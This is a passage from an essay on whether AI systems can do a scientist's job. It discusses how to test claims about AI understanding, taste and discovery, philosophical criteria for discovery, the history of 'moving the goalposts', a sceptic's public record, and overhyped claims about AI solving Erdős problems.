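Sceptics also make claims that are hard to test. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) favours developing AI scientists, but it says that no language model can replicate the "compass" of beauty, because beauty "cannot be simulated". That claim doesn't identify anything that a scientist with the compass would do and a model without it would not. Feser's position, that no performance could turn simulated intelligence into the real thing, goes further and rules out such evidence in advance. Popper would have called this position metaphysical, but he thought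 unscientific theories could be enlightening, and Feser may be right. But someone who thinks an AI could give any possible performance without understanding can't also cite its lack of understanding to predict that it will fail.

A quality that nobody can see, such as understanding or taste, is still testable if it makes a difference to something observable. Psychologists test for anxiety through the behaviour it should produce, and Popper counted psychology as a science as long as it didn't rest on introspection. Such a quality is untestable only if its defenders won't say what difference it makes, or if they take back their answer whenever a machine passes the test.

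Testing whether a model understands chess gives a small example. Gelman's *Retroactively Validated Hype* quotes the economist Gary Smith, who describes how Abhijit Mahabal proposed a new version of the game to OpenAI's o1 model. In this version, the knights and bishops swap starting squares, and each moves as the other normally does. Anyone who understands chess can see that only the names have changed. The model praised its "mind-bending tactics" and recommended playing a few rounds to get used to it. A reader commented that a later OpenAI model spotted the trick immediately. Another warned that the puzzle was by then on the internet, so later models might have seen the answer.

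The statistician Andrew Gelman's lesson is that anyone claiming an AI can do something should name the model and give the date. A company may say its AI can do something that it can't yet do. If a new model can do it a year later, the hype looks justified in retrospect, even though the sceptic was right about the old model.

Taste in choosing problems would take longer to test. Someone could give an AI and several experienced chemists the same twenty research proposals, ask each to pick the five most promising, and some years later compare their choices with what the projects had produced. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models only appear to perform abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to the explanation that best fits it. To test that claim, someone has to specify what mistakes a system would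 make if it only appeared to perform abduction, but would avoid if it really did.

Bisht and colleagues show that a sceptic can make a specific, testable objection. They argue that current models tend to think alike, not that AI scientists are impossible. In their experiment, 12 models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. The objection would be much weaker if next year's models produced a much wider range of hypotheses on the same tasks.

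### Are "novel" and "useful" too vague?

Edward Parker concluded in a RAND commentary of June 2025 that "novel" and "useful" are too subjective for one case to settle the matter, a difficulty that remains even when a claim names a model and a budget. He had hoped that scientific discovery would avoid the weaknesses of exams, which companies can game, and of art, where anyone can deny that a work is truly creative. A confirmed prediction would at least be objective. But anyone can produce a new and correct result by chaining together a few known facts. The hard part is finding one that matters, which researchers judge partly by fashion and a sense of beauty. Parker expected a "messy middle ground" for several years.

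In mathematics this forecast held for about seventeen months. Parker had named pure mathematics as the most likely exception, because a computer can check a proof. He missed that the rest of his argument does not apply to a famous open problem. Mathematicians had agreed for generations that the Riemann hypothesis was important, so nobody could call it a minor question after an AI helped to prove it. Parker also said he would be proved wrong if a researcher's prompt produced something far beyond the researcher's own capacity and the result changed the course of a field. Alpöge's account of Claude going beyond his command of some of the mathematics nearly meets the first condition. It is too early to know whether the proof will change the course of the field.

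His doubt about credit has held up better, since Alpöge also steered the project. In laboratory science, the messy middle ground looks much as he predicted. Biologists can reasonably disagree about the importance of the viral enzyme system that Claude agents found, at least until someone works out what it does.

Parker's argument is strongest against the claim that an AI can do a scientist's job. People agree that a famous problem is important only because people chose it long ago, and a scientist who picks her own questions can't rely on such agreement. Still, universities already hire chemists on the recommendation of referees who disagree about what is interesting. A tester could mix research questions from an AI with questions from working chemists and ask a panel to rate them without knowing which were which. If the panel disagreed as much about the chemists' questions as about the AI's,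 the vagueness of "useful" would be a problem for judging any scientist, human or AI.

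## The view that results alone do not make a scientist

Some people would refuse to call an AI a scientist even if a panel of chemists rated its research questions as highly as their colleagues' and laboratories confirmed most of its results. They think the word describes a role that requires more than being right. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026), a philosophical paper on machines that help set research agendas, asks which abilities the role of researcher requires. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several, including knowing one's own limits, understanding what one finds, and asking questions that nobody else would ask. A proposed ability helps settle the dispute only if someone could observe whether an AI has it.

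### Competence and self-knowledge

In *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, the philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025) argues that a discovery is an achievement. By this standard, the Roman child who fell through a hole in the ground into the remains of Nero's palace, the Domus Aurea, did not make a discovery, because the fall was luck. Under her competence principle, a finding counts as a scientific discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field. The finder must either have reached it by reasoning that specialists would recognise or be able to explain afterwards why it matters. Her meta-reflection principle adds that the finder must have some insight into that competence, including its limits.

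She concludes that current AI meets neither condition. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, set out the reasoning before criticising it. A model learns to predict from data, and nobody can easily tell whether a particular answer came from features a chemist would care about or from an accident of the dataset. If the model gives reasons, they may not be the ones it used. As Duede and Friedman point out, this supports suspending judgement more than a firm no. Human scientists often can't say how they reached an idea either.

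Instead of suspending judgement, a tester could examine an AI's reasons and its self-knowledge. Suppose an AI recommends a battery material because wide channels run through its crystal. The tester can give it a second crystal that is almost the same except that something blocks the channels. If the AI recommends that one just as strongly, the channels weren't its reason. To test self-knowledge, the tester can ask how confident the AI is in each prediction before a laboratory checks it. About four in five of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should hold up, and its confidence should fall when the chemistry is unfamiliar. It should also be able to name the measurement most likely to change its prediction.

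### The student and the farmers

Duede and Friedman's main reply is that the two principles describe how people usually make discoveries, but a discovery can happen without either. In late 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, was monitoring the chart recorder of a new radio telescope. She noticed what she called "scruff", bursts from one patch of sky that repeated at a fixed interval. She couldn't explain them or tell whether they conflicted with any astrophysical theory. She gathered more data and told her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and only later learned that she had found the first known pulsar, a spinning star that sends out regular pulses. If discovery required competence in astrophysics, she would not have discovered it, a conclusion Duede and Friedman find absurd.

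The pulsar example is less decisive than they think. Bell Burnell knew what the recorder normally produced and could see that the pulsar's signal was different, and a defender of the competence principle could fairly call that competence. So the example counts against a principle that requires mastery of theory, but not against a more modest one, which would also be much easier for an AI to satisfy.

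Duede and Friedman propose identifying discoverers by their success in revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge, rather than by their cognitive abilities. Bell Burnell revealed a gap, because nothing astronomers knew explained her signal. Palaeontologists bridged a known gap when they found the fossil *Tiktaalik* in 2004, after years of searching the Canadian Arctic for a form between fish and four-legged animals. The farmers who struck the Terracotta Army while digging a well in China in 1974 did neither. They accidentally exposed some broken pottery, and archaeologists worked out what it meant.

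This account has to distinguish success from good luck, and doing so may require appealing to competence again. Duede and Friedman answer that Bell Burnell noticed the irregularity and responded by collecting more data from that part of the sky. Other people could observe her response, whatever was going on in her head. The session transcripts provide the same kind of evidence for the Claude agent that noticed repeats in viral DNA, so on their account the agent has a good claim to have revealed a gap.

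Their own example of an AI bridging a gap is more modest. Programmers have long wanted a better rule for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A standard rule puts each item where it will leave the least room. Researchers had a language model write new rules as code, and a separate program tested each rule and counted the bins it used. The system then gave the model some of the best rules to improve, and repeated this about a million times. The final rule, which nobody had thought of before, packs bins tightly but avoids leaving spaces too small to use. But the researchers chose the problem and wrote the program that scored the rules, so the case shows an AI bridging a gap that people had already measured.

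Duede and Friedman also deny that making a discovery makes an AI a scientist, or that it should win prizes. They think competence and self-reflection are useful in science even though discovery doesn't require them. A scientist who can explain why her finding matters saves her colleagues from having to work it out, and helps them decide where to spend money and time. The work of judging which results matter became conspicuous when OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, complained to The Indian Express about leaving researchers to check, without pay, a flood of proofs that might not even be written for people to read. An AI would do this part of a scientist's job if it ranked its results by importance before publication and specialists independently ranked them in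 much the same way.

Some scientists told Duede and Friedman that a discoverer also needs standing, meaning that the community must accept her as entitled to present findings. Duede and Friedman grant that most AI systems lack standing but doubt that discovery depends on it. Ignaz Semmelweis discovered that handwashing reduced deaths from childbed fever, yet his profession ostracised him. Standing seems more important to being a scientist than to making a discovery, because colleagues must be able to rely on a scientist's word. In practice, an AI would have standing once laboratories regularly spent their own money following up its reports without asking which human vouched for them.

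### Understanding as something one can test

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. It would transform technology, but they think scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions. In an example close to the battery chemist's work, they imagine a computer finding the best energy-storage material yet. They consider this a great discovery, but not understanding unless chemists could use the underlying principle elsewhere without rerunning the computation.

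The definition of understanding behind this view comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. They hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and that a theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. A battery chemist, for example, knows that lithium ions hop between sites in a crystal. She can say straight away that widening the narrowest point on their route will probably help them move, and then run a simulation to find out how much.

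Krenn and colleagues describe three ways a computer can contribute to science. It can work like a microscope and show people something they couldn't otherwise observe, it can give people an idea that they develop, or it can understand something itself. The researchers surveyed dozens of scientists and searched the literature, and in 2022 they found no example of the third.

One proposal gives two conditions, either of which would show that a machine had gained understanding. The machine could recognise the qualitative consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context, or it could pass its understanding on to a human expert. In a test based on the second condition, a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions teacher and student separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, across a variety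 of contexts, the teacher is judged to understand the theory.

De Regt later criticised this test with Gonzalez Barman, Caron and colleagues in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2023). They object that a good teacher might fail because the student is a poor learner. This objection has limited force because Krenn and colleagues call passing the test a sufficient condition for understanding, so failing it doesn't prove a lack of understanding. It does count against their further claim that a machine which truly understands something can always explain it. A more damaging objection is that a teacher and a student who are equally wrong would pass. Gonzalez Barman and colleagues also think the result would depend too much on the choice of referee.

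They would rather test the student before and after the lessons, with different questions on the same material, and test the teacher separately. The student's improvement measures the teaching, and the teacher's own score measures understanding. The questions come in three kinds:

| Question | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Access to the relevant facts | What is the charge of the electron? |
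| Why? | Ability to build an explanation | Why did one patient rather than another improve with a treatment? |
| What if? | Ability to work out how things would differ | What happens to a bouncing weight if its spring breaks? |

Gonzalez Barman and colleagues treat understanding as an ability that comes in degrees. They would judge a machine's understanding as examiners judge a student's, by the answers it gives. "What if" questions count most, because answering them requires a good explanation and some skill in using it.

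To limit contamination, Gonzalez Barman and colleagues advise testers to choose questions whose answers are hard to find. To test for new understanding, they suggest that specialists list questions nobody can yet answer, record the AI's answers, and mark them once research has settled the questions. In the chemist's field, a tester could take a newly discovered conductor and list twenty changes to its composition. Several chemists and an AI without access to simulation software would each predict which changes raise the conductivity and explain why. Laboratories would then make the compounds. If the AI did as well as the chemists, and chemists who read its explanations did better on a second set of compounds, it would be hard to say what kind of understanding the AI still lacked, other than the feeling of understanding.

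*EurekaBench* (2026) attempts to measure whether agents reach insights as well as correct solutions. By its standard, a good mechanism predicts the experimental data and also helps people understand a wider range of related phenomena. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025) argues that human understanding must remain a core goal of basic science, even if AI someday represents parts of nature that people can't. That is a reasonable view of what science is for, but it gives no reason to doubt an AI's ability, and an AI that taught its findings well would serve the goal.

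### What the training leaves out

Bisht and colleagues doubt that current systems could do all this unaided in the natural sciences, because of how companies train and deploy the systems. They make an exception for mathematics because it has proof checkers.

Their argument begins with the choice of problem. They think AI encourages the McNamara fallacy, which is to measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% narrowing of the range of topics studied. The study suggests that AI tools pull research toward questions with plenty of data, but because it covers people using those tools, it doesn't show what an AI would choose to study.

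Scientists also know things they never write down. In battery research, this includes which published recipes leave unwanted by-products, which impressive conductivities come from the shape of the sample, and which families of compounds several groups have quietly given up on. A model trained on published papers learns little of this. Bisht and colleagues mention a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model, trained partly on unpublished failed reactions, chose conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. The study supports their point that failures are valuable. It also shows that a model can close the gap when somebody supplies the records, so the limit may not last. A laboratory could test an AI for this practical knowledge by choosing fifty published recipes it has tried but never reported on, and asking the AI which ones failed.

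Another problem comes from the last stage of training, when companies adjust their models toward answers that human raters prefer. Bisht and colleagues argue that this pushes models toward the consensus. They asked models to propose hypotheses that extended published papers. When all ten hypotheses came from one model, the effective number of distinct ideas was 2.9 in materials science and 2.6 in biology. Taking the ten from ten different models raised it only to 3.6 and 3.1. A chemist who consults models from several companies may therefore get roughly the same opinion from each. But the experiment compared models only with each other, and ten chemists from similar departments might not have done much better. Giving the same papers to groups of scientists would show whether they produce more varied ideas.

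Bisht and colleagues also worry that models will discard results that contradict their training data. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for years, but he eventually won a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern. Claude's viral repeats are only weak evidence against this view, because they were undescribed but didn't contradict any theory. A better test would be to hide a few real anomalies like Shechtman's among ordinary instrument faults and see which ones the AI chose to investigate.

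### Questions nobody has dared to ask

In *The Einstein AI model*, published in March 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a bolder version of this complaint. He recalls that he was a straight-A student who could predict what examiners would ask. When he started a PhD, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher because he struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are building students like him, or "yes-men on servers". Copernicus proposed that the earth goes round the sun, against everything he could have read. Wolf wants an AI that can likewise ask "What if everyone is wrong about this?" when the textbooks, the experts and common knowledge all agree.

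Wolf says his standard is very high. He estimates that shifts on this scale happen once or twice a year in the whole of science. A spectacular move in Go wouldn't qualify, though inventing Go might. He expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' before long, and didn't think that would qualify either. By his own account, Wolf himself was doing research while falling well short of this standard. So his argument is a reason to doubt the prediction he was answering, that data centres full of Einsteins would soon compress a century of discovery into a decade, but it doesn't show that an AI can't do the battery chemist's job.

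Wolf also wrote that language models hadn't generated new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. By late 2026 that was a poor guide to what they could do in mathematics. His point about questions is harder to dismiss, since people had posed the Riemann hypothesis and chosen the enzyme family that Claude searched. He suggests testing a model on a recent discovery it couldn't have read about, to see whether it begins to ask the right questions.

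An AI can easily produce a thousand questions that contradict the textbooks, and one of them may turn out to be brilliant. The AI is impressive only if it picks that one out. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which AI systems would record every hypothesis before testing it, and this would work for daring questions too. The evidence to look for is a question that the AI ranked near the top of a short list, that most specialists dismissed at the time, and that later changed what they worked on. The AI would have to do this more than once, and the register would show how many of its other top-ranked questions led nowhere.

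### What solving problems is for

The same worry has arisen in mathematics, where AI's results are strongest. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI's release, Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. According to The Indian Express, he called further blind optimisation of problem-solving "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help mathematicians explore but aren't their destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can yield more valuable ideas than the final solution, and an AI that solves the problem too quickly may keep people from ever having those ideas.

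Tao had described the goals more fully in July, in a talk reported in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). First somebody finds and checks a proof, and AI is already good at both. Then somebody has to explain it well enough for other mathematicians to understand, value and use it. The most successful results eventually get into textbooks, where engineers and physicists find them. Tao warned of 100,000-line proofs that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the AI. The Riemann proof comes uncomfortably close to his description, since Alpöge himself could not understand some of its mathematics.

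William Thurston emphasised understanding, as Tao does, long before AI proofs. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he measured mathematicians' success by whether they enabled people "to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics", not by whether they met a production quota of theorems. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map on a plane. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a huge computer calculation, and the proof was controversial. Thurston thought that few of the people who complained doubted the proof, and that they objected because it didn't help them understand why the theorem was true.

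So mathematicians did not invent this standard to keep AI out. But Thurston was not neutral, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. He was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and cited his work on three-dimensional shapes as an example. He had offered a grand insight without publishing the whole proof, which is nearly the opposite of what worries Tao. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Mathematicians in 1994 disagreed about how much understanding mattered compared with rigour, and Tao's audience may well disagree too.

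Thurston playfully defined mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics". Taken literally, this excludes all machines, however good their explanations. His measure of success doesn't exclude them, because an AI could help people to think more clearly. If AI systems learned to explain their proofs well, Tao's complaint about unreadable proofs would no longer apply. His complaint about lighthouses would still apply, and might apply more strongly. But that complaint is about what AI does to human mathematicians, not whether AI can do their work.

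The explanations are fairly easy to test. A group of number theorists could read the AI's account of the Riemann proof and then try to prove a related result that they couldn't prove before. It will take longer to find out whether the proof has become part of mathematics. In five or ten years, people can count the papers that use its methods to prove something else, leaving out those that only cite the Riemann hypothesis as true. A fair comparison would be with important proofs by human mathematicians, because most published theorems never get into a textbook.

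## Changing the test after it has been passed

Thurston asked for understanding in 1994, when no machine was close to doing a mathematician's job, so he can't have invented the requirement to keep AI out. Other requirements look more suspicious, because people began to insist on them only after a machine had met the previous one. Moving the goalposts means replacing an agreed test with a harder one after a machine passes it, with no reason other than the pass. AI researchers have accused their critics of this for half a century, sometimes fairly. But a pass can also show that the test was a bad one, and then it makes sense to look for a better one.

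### Half a century of complaints

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In 1971 the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported an early version from his American colleague Bertram Raphael, who suggested that "artificial intelligence" was a collective name for the problems nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. By that definition, a problem leaves the field as soon as somebody solves it, even if nobody is prejudiced against machines.

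In about 1970, Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who later helped to design modern user interfaces, said that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", according to *CV*, a page on his website. People usually misquote him as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, which is close to Raphael's point. But Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to find another name for anything that a machine or an animal can do.

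In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called the effect on AI researchers an "odd paradox". Programs that worked became part of whatever trade had a use for them, and people stopped thinking of them as AI, as happened with software that reads printed text. Researchers were left with the problems they hadn't solved, which made the field look like a string of failures.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue won a whole match against Kasparov the following year. Hofstadter was also familiar with the AI effect.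 According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, he has argued that when machines acquire a skill, people downgrade it to something mechanical to preserve humanity's distinction.

### Three explanations

Scott Alexander's 2024 blog post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, on Astral Codex Ten, lists tests that AI had passed without convincing anyone. The Winograd schema, which asks what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence, came after conversation and chess. (In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell what "it" means.) Several AI scientists had said no machine would manage this without true understanding. When a language model did, some of them suspected it had seen the examples in training. People then proposed art, new proofs and hard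 scientific problems, and AI met each in a way that left room for doubt. AlphaFold, for instance, predicted the shapes of proteins, but people could say it did so mechanically.

Alexander offered three explanations:

- Intelligence is easier to imitate than anyone expected, so each advance was a cheap trick.
- People are too vain to credit a machine with intelligence, so they culpably move the goalposts.
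- Intelligence is always made of parts that aren't intelligent, so any system looks like mere search or statistics once someone explains how it works.

He accepted all three explanations. A single advance tends to look like a trick, and the whole series looks more like people changing the test after it has been passed, but on reflection he leaned toward the last explanation.

The explanation that a system passed a test by using a trick is the easiest to check, because a trick usually works on only one kind of task. This explanation fits Deep Blue very well, and it also fits ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that fooled some users but could do little else. It fits much less well when one model can write software, pass law exams and prove theorems.

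Different people proposed the different tests, which Alexander's list tends to hide and which weakens the charge of vanity. Someone who thought the Winograd schema required understanding never promised to be convinced by a game of chess. If one group of critics gives up when a machine passes their test, and another group with a harder test then gets more attention, critics will seem to have changed their test even though none of them has. The charge applies only to a person or organisation that set one test and then demanded another.

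If intelligence consists of unintelligent parts, then finding a molecule is no less intelligent because an AI system did it by trying thousands of candidates. But the result doesn't prove that the system can do anything else, so a sceptic may still reasonably ask for another test. The sceptic needs a way to choose one that isn't just an excuse to dismiss the result.

### When a new test is fair

Philosophers of science have worked on a similar problem, because scientists also revise their theories when the evidence goes against them. Karl Popper allowed this only if the revision made the theory easier to refute. A revision that only explains away the bad result is ad hoc. Imre Lakatos applied a related standard to whole research programmes. A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts, and degenerating if they only explain away known failures.

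A 2026 essay, *Summits and Goalposts*, applies Lakatos's distinction to AI using two examples from astronomy. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding small circles, called epicycles, to match the observed motions of the planets, but these additions did not predict anything new. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found Neptune.

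A sceptic whose test a machine has passed can defend her view the way the astronomers who found Neptune defended Newton's theory, by making a new prediction that others can check. Suppose she said that only a system that understood chemistry could pass a certain exam, and a language model then passes it. She may reply that the exam turned out to need only a good memory. That is a serious reply if she also says which chemistry problems the model will therefore get wrong, so that somebody can try them. Otherwise she has only adjusted her view to fit the result, as astronomers once did by adding epicycles.

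A scientist who changes the test after a machine has passed it should have a reason that is older than the result, or at least independent of it. Finding the exam paper in the model's training data would be an independent reason. The machine's passing is not, although it may prompt her to notice something she had overlooked. *Summits and Goalposts* gives an example from a seminar on friendship with chatbots. A student who had made friends online, entirely through text, realised that they had all assumed they would meet if one of them ever travelled nearby. Nobody had mentioned this condition before chatbots existed, but the student could check it against friendships between people, and it held there. A scientist who proposes a new requirement for AI can likewise check whether her profession has been relying on it already.

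The new test should also apply to people, because a test that most working chemists would fail doesn't test for professional science. There should also be something a machine could do that would count as passing, since otherwise it isn't a test.

Finally, she should concede that the model passed the original test. She said the exam required understanding, so she must now say either that the model understands chemistry or that she was wrong about the exam. If she was wrong, she should also be less sure about the next test. Hofstadter conceded that he had been wrong about chess. He also had a reason for no longer accepting chess as a test, apart from disliking the result, because Deep Blue plainly lacked the general intelligence he had expected a winner to need.

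The ARC-AGI puzzles are a longer-running case. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and published a set of puzzles to measure it. People found nearly all of them easy, while the best AI systems scored about 5%. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored about 80%. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version in early 2025, and leading models took about a year to approach human level on it. They released an interactive third version in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it that spring. *Summits and Goalposts* defends the series as progressive, because Chollet and his colleagues state in advance which further abilities each version measures. Those in the third version include exploration and setting goals.

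That defence seems right, but it limits what we can conclude from the scores. The designers aim each version at things current models do badly, so a score near zero on a new version partly results from how they chose the puzzles. Given what happened to the first two versions, such a score is a poor reason to expect models to still be failing in two years.

### A sceptic on the record

Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of ideal learning agents, has left an unusually full record of setting a test and reacting to the results. In February 2025 he wrote that language models had failed a crucial test, one on which his wider view depended, because they had never done anything important. He said they hadn't proved a theorem that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science. One small new idea would refute "precisely zero", but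 it wouldn't count as doing something important.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for counterexamples. He had heard a rumour about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a different set-up, which solved the problem. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it must be on the internet somewhere, but he searched and couldn't find it.

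Readers offered better-documented cases, and other readers found fault with them. An OpenAI model's idea about immune cells that become exhausted inside tumours had awed an immunologist, but someone asked in reply whether anyone had shown that the idea worked. When somebody complained that people could find a reason to dismiss any example, Wyeth gave a clearer standard. A proof of any open conjecture in mathematics would count, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose.

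The most awkward example was a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez. Language models suggested an interesting conjecture to them and then, without seeing their proof, found a more elegant one. The authors had to pick that proof out from many wrong ones. Wyeth said the paper shifted his view slightly, but he objected that people had proved the result first and that it might not have been new. Both objections follow from the word "novel" in his original statement, so he hadn't changed the test.

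The reader who brought up the paper thought this way of judging models was misleading. A mathematician looking for an insight may think of five half-baked generalisations, reject four and find that the fifth fails too, but notice a useful trick along the way. If a model supplies the candidates and a person throws out the bad ones, they have produced the insight together. People who give the human all the credit until a model can do every part alone will see no progress for a long time and then be surprised by a sudden leap. This is a good argument about forecasting, but it doesn't refute Wyeth's claim about what models could do by themselves.

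In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, announced that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in one of his proofs about quantum computing. Its first answer was wrong, but after Aaronson spent about half an hour explaining its mistakes, GPT-5 suggested a function that worked. Wyeth wrote that the situation was now much less clear, that perhaps he should admit he had been wrong, and that anything slightly more convincing would change his mind. He later reported that Aaronson now thought the trick should have been obvious and that a person had already found a better one. Wyeth said this left him less impressed.

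That is the closest Wyeth came to changing the test after it had been passed. As Aaronson had said in his original post, mathematicians often find a clever step obvious once they have seen it. They also often improve on one another's proofs. Neither fact would lead anyone to deny that a graduate student's idea was new. Aaronson's repeated corrections of the model gave Wyeth a stronger reason for caution.

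On other matters he clearly risked being wrong. In 2025 he suspected that much of the apparent progress in AI came from training for benchmarks. He expected measurements by METR, a research organisation, to show this before models could handle software tasks that take a person eight hours. He also bet on those measurements with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster. Within a year of his original post he wrote that his model of AI progress didn't seem to be holding up very well, because he had underestimated how far reasoning models could go. He still hadn't seen a very convincing original insight from a language model, and he wondered whether he was changing his mind too much. In early 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 received its score, he conceded the bet. He said he now thought extremely capable AI was more likely than not to arrive within a few years. He added that his old predictions were probably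 wrong, though a few related ones had held up.

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Paul Erdős posed the conjecture in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wyeth had asked for a proof, but a disproof settles an open conjecture just as well. Nobody had constructed the conjecture for an AI to solve, and it also met the conditions about importance and past human effort that Erik Hoel lists in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*.

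The result refutes the broad view that Demski attributed to Wyeth, that language models aren't capable of novel research. It doesn't show that "precisely zero" was false in February 2025, when the models were much weaker.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had also been sceptical. In 2025 a commenter on one of Wyeth's posts pointed out that Litt still knew of no case in which a language model had come up with a new idea. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Litt's concession that the unit distance result was the first produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

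The same commenter had predicted that language models might become good at proving or disproving conjectures but not at inventing new mathematical concepts. Someone who held that view in 2025 can fairly keep using it as a test, since it allowed for results like the unit distance one. Someone who first drew the distinction in June 2026 would need another reason for it.

A weaker response is that the model only combined methods mathematicians already knew. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI Solves an 80 Year Old Erdős Problem* agrees that it worked with known ideas. The model's contribution was to work from the assumption that Erdős was wrong and keep trying until it found a counterexample. The article says that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. It also mentions that Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, soon improved the model's bound. People would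 not normally hold a later improvement against the person who first disproved a conjecture.

### How claimants shift

People who promote AI can make the test easier by calling a weaker result a discovery. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana presented what it called an AI scientist and said that the system's papers were good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Astral Codex Ten points out that the only judge was another AI. That AI agreed fairly well with human reviewers, but it may have seen their decisions in training, and it apparently accepted only one of the system's eighty papers.

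In a more embarrassing case, an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, explained that he marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. This was useful work, but the executive had described a literature search as a discovery, and he deleted the post.

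Real solutions soon followed. By February, Howlett (2026) had reported in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that language models had helped to solve a number of minor longstanding problems. In May, Bloom himself helped to verify the unit distance result. The sceptics were still right that the executive's claim about GPT-5 was wrong, although anyone looking back from the end of 2026 might think he had merely been a little early.

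Gelman described this pattern in *Retroactively Validated Hype*, and he thinks it makes AI unlike most subjects of hype. Believers in the hyperloop never got a working one. But when a critic publishes a chatbot's embarrassing failure, the company has many capable people who can work on it, and a later model may well succeed. Promoters therefore learn that they can make premature claims with little consequence.

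It helps to write the claim down and grade it on a fixed date. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investment firm Air Street Capital, does this with its own predictions. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* gives the wording and grades of the earlier ones, including a series about AI in research:

| Year published | Prediction, in short | Grade a year later |
|---|---|---|
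| 2023 | Self-improving agents far surpass the best earlier results in a complex setting, such as a major video game, tool use or science | Miss |
| 2024 | A major machine-learning conference or workshop accepts a paper generated by an AI scientist | Hit |
| 2025 | Open-ended agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish, including the experiment and the paper | Partial |
| 2026 | An AI team that sets its own agenda beats human-led research on AI models, with equal time and computing | Due in 2027 |

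The State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* says that the 2025 prediction "raises the bar again". The 2025 prediction does set a higher bar than the 2024 one. It is less clear that the 2024 prediction raised the bar, since getting one paper into a workshop looks easier than far surpassing every earlier system. The 2024 prediction came true when a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, accepted a paper from Sakana's second system. Workshops usually have a lower bar than their host conferences. Alexander had predicted that an AI paper would eventually barely meet a journal's standards and convince nobody, and this was a milder version of that.

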